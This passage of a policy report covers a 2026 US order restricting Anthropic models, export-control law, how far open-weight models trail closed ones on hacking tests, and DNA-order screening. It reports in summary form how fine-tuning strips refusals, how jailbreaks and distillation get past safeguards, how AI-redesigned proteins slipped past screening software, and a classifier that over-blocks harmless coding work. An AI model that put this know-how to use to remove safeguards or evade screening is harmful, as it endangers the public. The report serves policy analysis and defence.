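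Nationality is also a problem for controls on weights, because many of the people who work on the weights are foreign. Rozenshtein warns that a strict rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair a model's safeguards and, in the long run, make it hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. The June letter created the same problem until Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5.

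### A lawsuit and a stalled bill

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The company, which has employees in Canada, said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also said that every day without the model made it less likely to survive. That is a strong claim, since the model had been on sale for only three days, but losing a new model can badly hurt a small company that has rebuilt its service around it.

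Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It also argued that the model or its answers could count as "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from control. The suit was still pending when Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Courts usually don't rule on a withdrawn order unless the government seems likely to repeat it, so the case may end without settling whether access to a model is an export.

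The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items. Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks that power now, and Congress could settle the question by passing it. The House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

Legislators were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips, so it is uncertain how far the bill would cover models. According to Baker McKenzie, the House text covers remote access to goods, software or technology whose use could seriously endanger national security. The Senate version is narrower and applies to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who access controlled items through cloud infrastructure, such as servers and processors, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), one of its sponsors.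 It would not obviously cover a chatbot and would not cover a user in London.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it on 30 July as still moving through Congress. If it has not become law when a new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS's November rule on rented chips also left the matter unresolved, because it requires a licence to supply the hardware to a data centre but not to answer a prompt. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

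### Easy to switch off, hard to aim

The order was easy to enforce. It bound one company, which obeyed within hours, and anyone with an account could see that the models were gone. A government could not withdraw a model that people had already downloaded, and it would find it harder to compel a company outside its jurisdiction.

Almost all the people who lost access were of no interest to the government. The order defined a foreign person as anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, along with organisations incorporated abroad. A network address shows roughly where a user is but not their legal status, so it cannot distinguish a German student in Boston from her American flatmate. Many customers are companies, and one like Legion may have Americans and Canadians using the same account.

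Checking passports would have excluded many honest foreigners and might still have missed the intended target. A military intelligence service could presumably use resellers or false accounts, as distillers allegedly did, or recruit an American to open an account.

Lutnick's partial exemption in effect dropped nationality as the test for access, because it named organisations and included their foreign employees. This is practical for a limited number of known defenders, but not for a product sold to the public. By then the order had kept Mythos 5 from those defenders for two weeks, and Axios reported that it had also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

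The longer-term damage is harder to measure. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, even inferior ones, citing encryption and communications satellites among other examples. An 18-day interruption will not create a rival industry, but foreign banks and hospitals now know that they can lose access to an American model on a Friday evening. Reinsch doesn't think simply exporting more is the answer, because some of the technology will always reach adversaries. He also doubts that any technical fix can be permanent.

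Opinions about the government's motives differed. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ball also found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He said that when a firm's own publicity keeps likening what it sells to a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

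### What changed in 18 days

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the classifier modestly improved a system that already worked well, and it is hard to see why adding it turned a worldwide ban into a worldwide release.

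Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators access to important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from its staff. It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide people and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Some of this continued work the two sides had been doing for nearly two years.

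The settlement combined controls on the model with controls on its use. The new classifier controls use, because it limits what anyone can get the model to do, whatever their nationality. For the public version, the government gave up a rule about who could use the model in exchange for a better filter on what they could do with it. The filter also helps address the concern about foreign intelligence services, since a Russian officer using a false name gets the same refusal as everyone else. This protection lasts only as long as the filter works, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

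The list of partners for Mythos 5 is a model-level control, and it stayed in place after Commerce lifted the licence requirement. Anthropic said then that it was still coordinating with the government on which other domestic and foreign partners could have the model. Anthropic kept the same division in September, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Early testing and shared information about jailbreaks do not restrict anyone by themselves, but they can help officials and companies close gaps sooner.

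Other developers were also affected. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made government review before release voluntary, but in July Kessler told a House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not take part. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that the June letter had gone out without the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application receives.

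A voluntary review backed by such a threat works much like a licence, but without published criteria. Anthropic had asked instead for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could start without Congress by publishing a temporary control category that states which technical characteristics bring a model under control. Developers would then know the limit before releasing a model, but officials would first have to agree on how to measure it.

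## Kimi K3: how far downloadable models trail, and what Washington could do

After the June order, Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in one evening because every customer reached them through a service it controlled. Five weeks later, on 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, which would put it beyond the reach of any such order. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3 could hack and published their results on 23 July.

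### Two tests of hacking ability

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking. The top American models, which the assessment does not name, averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The hardest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

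A model that failed all 41 tasks might still succeed occasionally. If it had a 7 per cent chance on each task, it would fail all of them about one time in twenty (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). But the difference between no successes and 20 is too large to be luck.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven of theirs.

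An attacker can run the model repeatedly, so a one-in-ten success rate is more worrying than it sounds. At that rate, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). But in a real company each failed run might set off an alarm, whereas the simulated network has no defenders and its designers deliberately left a route through it. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody gives it initial access and directs it to do so.

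The scores also exaggerate how much more help a criminal would get from an American model. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so a criminal may find it more useful than a stronger American model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. If so, filters meant to stop misuse also slowed the spread of hacking ability, but only briefly. A month later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview.

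### How researchers measure the lag

A gap in test scores does not tell defenders how long they have. For that they need the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Suppose F(s) is the best score that any closed model had reached by date s, and O(t) is the best score of any open-weight model at date t. The lag is then

L(t) = t − (the first date s on which F(s) ≥ O(t))

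The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses almost exactly this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), with a general index that scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had got that far 93 days before. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so a figure for the lag means little without a date.

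AISI measures how far a new open-weight model lags by finding the closed model that performs most like it and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, each testing one hacking skill, as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

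Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one score. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The underlying analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), measures that lag back from October. Measuring from late August, when Z.ai published the weights, would give four to six months. This choice of date explains most of the apparent disagreement between Epoch and AISI.

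| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months at release |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months at release |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

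### Why hacking lags further behind

Raschka's index covers general ability, and open models seem to be further behind in hacking. That, rather than the choice of date, would explain why his figure is so much lower than the others. Kimi K3.1 Pro allows a direct comparison of the two lags. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, it did about as well as a model that Anthropic released on 9 June. Moonshot published the weights 148 days after that release, so the model was about five months behind in hacking and two months behind in general ability.

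*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, too few runs for the difference to be meaningful. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of the network, where Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Neither model completed the hardest range, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so. Again, the networks had no active defenders.

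In June, the US government tried to keep two models, including Mythos 5, from every foreigner. On AISI's evidence, anyone with the hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro had hacking ability comparable to Mythos 5's by early November. The order would therefore have kept that level of ability scarce for only about five months, even if it had stayed in force and nobody had evaded it.

Companies may also tune their models for popular general benchmarks, which would make the general lag look smaller than it is in practice. Epoch's researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and analysing data. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind that closed models handled best. Hacking is also not the only skill with a longer lag, since open models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly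 from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI's figure for the gap in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and in December the institute said the gap had broadly held since then. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Changes this small could easily reflect which company happened to release a model just before the count.

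Even if the lag stays constant, attackers get better tools each year. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, though well behind the best closed models by then, could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

### Price and hardware

The price of running a model also matters to attackers. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs might not make up for V4-Pro's weakness, since it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even at release. But cheap attempts are valuable to an attacker who has many poorly defended targets and needs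 to get into only a few.

People with little money face a further delay because of the hardware, although anyone can rent time on the chips that the largest models need. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's general performance within a year. That lag is more relevant to an individual who wants to keep everything on a private machine, where no host can notice what he is doing. A government worried about well-funded criminals should plan around the shorter lag of the largest downloadable models.

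### Models that nobody outside has used

All these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer had it earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores with private models. He counts only publicly available models, which excludes Mythos Preview, offered by Anthropic to selected defenders from 7 April.

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model published on 1 December, matched Fable 5, which had gone on public sale 175 days earlier. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as well as Fable 5, Ergo trailed the first model at that level by 238 days, or longer if Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview well before announcing it. AISI likewise cautions that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

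The hidden lead matters when measuring how far Chinese companies are behind American ones. It is less useful to a hospital, which cannot use a secret model to search its systems for flaws. The adaptation buffer starts when defenders get access to the model, or at least a warning specific enough to act on. A developer that keeps a strong model entirely to itself lengthens the lag without giving anyone else more time to prepare.

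AISI's method could also make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not try special techniques to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Once a model is released, thousands of people can look for such techniques. AISI warns against assuming that open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By December, an open model had at least matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges.

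### Why publication is final

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. A court could order Moonshot to take down its download page, but existing copies would remain, as copies of PGP did.

Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but that doesn't replace the original, and an attacker has no reason to switch. If Anthropic finds a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, it can close it for every customer at once.

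A downloaded model does keep the refusals it was trained to give. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves much of what it learned earlier in the weights. Fine-tuning can therefore undo the refusals, and AISI says this is often easy.

Hardly anyone would need to remove the safeguards from recent Chinese models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, which covered offensive hacking and biology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

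These developers could have trained their models to refuse more requests. Refusals would not stop a skilled criminal, who could remove them, but they might deter people who would misuse a model only if it took no effort, much as the encryption controls of the 1990s held back casual users.

The last chance to act is between a model's launch and the publication of its weights, a period of about eleven days for Kimi K3 and two weeks for GLM-5.3. AISI and CAISI showed that outsiders can run at least a few useful tests in that time, although they could estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from only one benchmark. They had no power to delay Moonshot, whatever they found. The Chinese government might have been able to, but the American government could only try to persuade it to do so.

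### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A safeguard has a better chance of surviving release if the model never learns the dangerous material. In a 2025 experiment called *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used automated filters to remove documents about dangerous biology from some models' training data, which added less than 1 per cent to the computing. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than the others but did about as well on unrelated tasks.

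The researchers then attacked their own safeguard by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were substantially resistant, by more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training. Removing a safeguard by fine-tuning is usually easy because it only requires changing how a model uses knowledge it already has. The filtered models lacked that knowledge, so fine-tuning had to teach it.

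The computing needed for such an attack is nevertheless small. By the rule of thumb for training compute, one pass through the text takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

A single H100 could do that in about ten hours. Collecting the right text is harder, because an attacker has to know what to look for. Someone who knows that needs the model less, so the safeguard is most useful against people who lack that expertise.

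Filtering has a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A capable model that was never trained on material about a pathogen may still be able to read a paper about it and explain the method. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and an experiment with small models cannot rule that out. Filtering also proved ineffective on gpt-oss.

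The method suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses and still have a model that helps with most of medicine. But a developer cannot keep a model from learning about software flaws without also removing much of what programmers need to find and repair them. Z.ai was doing the opposite with GLM-5.3, whose selling point was its skill at finding flaws.

A law could require American developers to filter their training data, and evaluators could test whether the finished model lacks the filtered knowledge. The law would not bind Moonshot, but a Chinese developer might still filter its data voluntarily or because Beijing required it, since a pathogen would be as dangerous in China as anywhere else. Filtering would burden a developer little, and the weights would remain free to download.

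### What Washington had adopted

American officials worried that attackers would use Chinese open-weight models. They also worried that American companies would come to depend on the models, or that data would leak to China. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Most of the measures the government considered deal with dependence and do little about attackers.

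In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, and that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. By that standard, the government can act most effectively before publication, when a developer still needs chips, rented computing power and perhaps a rival's model to distil. After publication, the only good chokepoint is the small group of cloud companies that run very large models for others, and controls there cover customers who use those companies openly.

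| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Chip sellers and data centres | Running any published model |
| Removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force | Federal agencies and their suppliers | All private use, and use of other Chinese models |
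| Warnings and published test results | Issued | Nobody | All use |
| Adding developers to the Entity List | Not adopted | Suppliers of American goods and technology | Downloading and running their models |
| Financial sanctions | Threatened | Mainly Americans who deal with the company | Use of existing copies abroad |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Proposed | Cloud companies | Private use and hosting abroad |
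| Disclosing the use of Chinese models | Under discussion | American companies | All use, if disclosed |

The chip rule was the autumn's only binding measure aimed at limiting how strong the next Chinese model would be. Morrison Foerster notes that it came amid predictions that Congress would intensely scrutinize chip diversion. The rule arrived two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could delay a successor.

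### Blacklists, sanctions and cloud companies

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to serve. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June a panel of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, no developer of open models had been added to the list over distillation.

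A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy American equipment and software for its next model. It would not cover American downloads of the developer's models, because a company in Ohio that downloads Kimi K3 exports nothing to Moonshot. China-wide rules also already restrict the chips that matter most, which limits what a listing would add.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. In September he said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Financial sanctions generally stop Americans from doing business with the target, so they would cut off customers who pay Moonshot for its own service. They would be less effective against free downloads, because someone can copy the weights from another website without dealing with Moonshot. A user might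 also argue that published weights are "informational materials", as Legion LegalTech argued about Fable 5.

Making companies liable for hosting Chinese models would affect more American users. Few businesses want to buy the hardware for a very large model, so most rent it from cloud providers. Those providers are large, known to the authorities and anxious to stay within the law. Their honest customers would lose a cheap model or have to move to a more expensive one. Criminals could still use a host in another country, and foreign intelligence services could use their own data centres. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. Some of them sell the chips or cloud services that run such models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

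### Removing DeepSeek from government computers

The Department of Homeland Security issued its order against DeepSeek in late July but made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order requires 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' software built on DeepSeek's technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek in its working systems. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

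The government can enforce such an order fairly easily, because it can inspect its own computers and its suppliers want to keep their contracts. The stated reason for the order is that sensitive data might reach China. That concern is sensible for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to the company. It is a weaker reason to ban weights that an agency runs on its own servers, since AISI points out that a privately hosted model need not return any data to its developer. A better reason for caution is that the model could still give biased answers or contain hidden weaknesses.

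The order covers one company, and the government was using a model from another. Reuters reported in September that a federal website had deployed Alibaba's Qwen to help people search proposed regulations. By then, the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### Warnings and forced disclosure

The official warnings include the joint test of Kimi K3 and the September advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies over distillation. A company may ignore such warnings, but they can be useful if defenders can learn from them when they need to be ready. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. An organisation that takes two years to replace old equipment should not wait for a more precise forecast.

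In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without a ban that could anger industry or Beijing. AsiaOne, which reported the discussions, did not say whether the idea was gaining support. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it. He and a colleague had already written to several companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, as part of an investigation into their use of Chinese AI.

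Disclosure would let customers take their business elsewhere, but it would be hard to enforce. A website's visitors cannot see which model answers them, so the authorities would need whistleblowers or access to the company's records. A firm that buys software from others may not know which models it contains. The rule would also have to define when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has substantially retrained, and the coding tool Cursor's Composer 2 model is built on a version of Kimi. Airbnb says it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

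None of this would have much effect on an attacker, who would not announce on a website which model he was using.

### American alternatives

Companies have mostly chosen Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough. The United States could reduce dependence on them without restricting anyone if American companies offered comparable models. Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection AI have published open-weight models, and Amazon added Ergo in December. On Raschka's index, though, Ergo was about three months further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. A business that needs the strongest model it can run on its own servers would still have a reason to choose the Chinese one.

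American open models would also not keep dangerous abilities scarce. If Amazon closed the three-month gap, attackers would have two equally strong models to choose from. An American developer is at least subject to American law, so Congress could require it to filter its training data or submit the model for testing before publishing the weights. But if those requirements weakened American models or delayed their release, some customers would go back to Kimi.

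## DNA orders and sexual deepfakes: two tests of controls away from the model

Once a model's weights are public, governments can still regulate how people use it and restrict the other things people need to cause harm. Turning the design for a virus into a real one requires DNA, which usually has to be bought from a company, so DNA suppliers are a physical chokepoint. Sexual deepfakes have no comparable chokepoint, because making a fake nude picture of a classmate takes only a photograph and a computer.

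### Checking an order for DNA

Laboratories have ordered synthetic DNA for decades. A customer sends a company a sequence written in the four chemical letters of the genetic code, called nucleotides, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that these orders are the best place to stop a biological attack. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA or its close relative RNA, and only a few companies can make the more complex pieces.

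Companies that screen DNA orders use software to compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and their staff check who the customer is. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so the company asks questions about a match before refusing the order. It doesn't need to know whether an AI model helped with the design. Screening controls a material, so it works just as well against someone who used a downloaded model as against someone who used a textbook.

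That makes screening attractive to critics of non-proliferation. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list better screening among the measures governments could take now without strong controls on AI development. They argue that an attacker must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

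Screening was voluntary for most of its history. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace it to episodes such as the 2006 purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Leading suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common checks. The US government published guidance in 2010 but did not require anyone to follow it.

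### A funding condition, a guideline and a proposal

The United States now enforces screening through research funding. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. President Trump ordered a stronger replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

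The new policy has penalties, which the old guidance lacked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers by placing trial orders. Previously, officials took suppliers at their word. The full policy takes effect in October 2027.

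In Britain, the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA, but compliance is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a legal duty to screen. The European Commission has proposed the broadest rule of the three, but it is not yet binding.

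| | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers that sell to them | Loss of funding for up to five years |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024 | Nobody | None |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue |

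The main gap in the American policy is that it doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A terrorist is even less likely to have it, so the policy protects against terrorists only if suppliers screen all their customers. Many suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find this simplest, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

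Congress could close this gap. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would regulate suppliers directly, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Life scientists, technologists and former White House officials have also backed legislation in a letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). California has considered its own bill, AB 1864, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that buyers could easily get around rules that differ from state to state.

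### How many suppliers screen

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of the world's DNA orders that suppliers screen, but there is a count of the suppliers that do so. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because the largest companies are more likely to screen and some suppliers may screen without disclosing it. Two big Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the consortium even though China has no national rule requiring screening.

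IFP estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers would have to screen orders before the risk fell meaningfully. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity research, set a goal of more than 80 per cent for 2030. They also want suppliers and governments to keep criminals unsure which companies screen.

A small calculation shows why the secrecy matters. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous order. Someone who picks a supplier at random is then caught with a probability of

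0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Someone who knows which suppliers don't screen orders runs almost no risk. But it is hard to keep those suppliers' names secret while telling every federally funded laboratory which suppliers are certified. A rule requiring all suppliers to screen would remove the problem, at least within the country that adopted it.

Screening can also fail where it exists. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory placed orders with 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped DNA fragments sufficient to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. This result is much worse than the coverage figures suggest, because the consortium's members have screened longest. It is also a failure of customer checks, which better software would not fix.

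American rules could have a large effect abroad. US customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep these customers, so a rule for the whole US market might reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. The chip controls depended on a similar advantage, although in that case American companies were the sellers. A supplier with no American customers could ignore the rule without losing business. Zakaria and colleagues cite interviews by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, in which researchers in 15 African countries reported that the companies they used did little or no screening.

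### Designs that software doesn't recognise

AI can weaken screening directly. Screening software mostly looks for similarity to known threats, and AI protein-design tools can rewrite a protein so that its genetic sequence looks quite different. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available tools to produce such variants on a computer and found that the screening software then in use did not reliably detect them. Before publishing, they worked with four suppliers of screening software on a fix, and the updated versions detected far more of the variants. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that there were more than 75,000 variants and that the updated software still missed a small fraction.

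The researchers never made the proteins, so they didn't show that the redesigned versions would work. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools of the time couldn't easily change a sequence enough to get past the repaired software without destroying the protein's function.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test, in which the software was given only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers concluded that the repaired tools were effective against widely used design tools. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, but they were candid about the limits. Detection became less reliable as designs grew less like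 any known protein, and the present method will fail if future design tools can make such proteins work. Software that predicts what a sequence does, or that considers a customer's other orders, might replace it, but none was ready for use.

Screening therefore has to keep improving, much as a compute threshold has to fall to keep covering the same ability. The 2024 American framework began by screening sequences of at least 200 nucleotides and planned to lower that minimum to 50, which is where the new policy starts. One advantage over controlling model weights is that a supplier can update its screening software overnight and apply it to any customer's next order.

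Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, could do more damage to the chokepoint. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised. Drawing on coverage in the journal Science, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy does not require owners to replace existing machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back but don't have to. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can also alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence, and calls screening one measure among many. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

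### The price of screening

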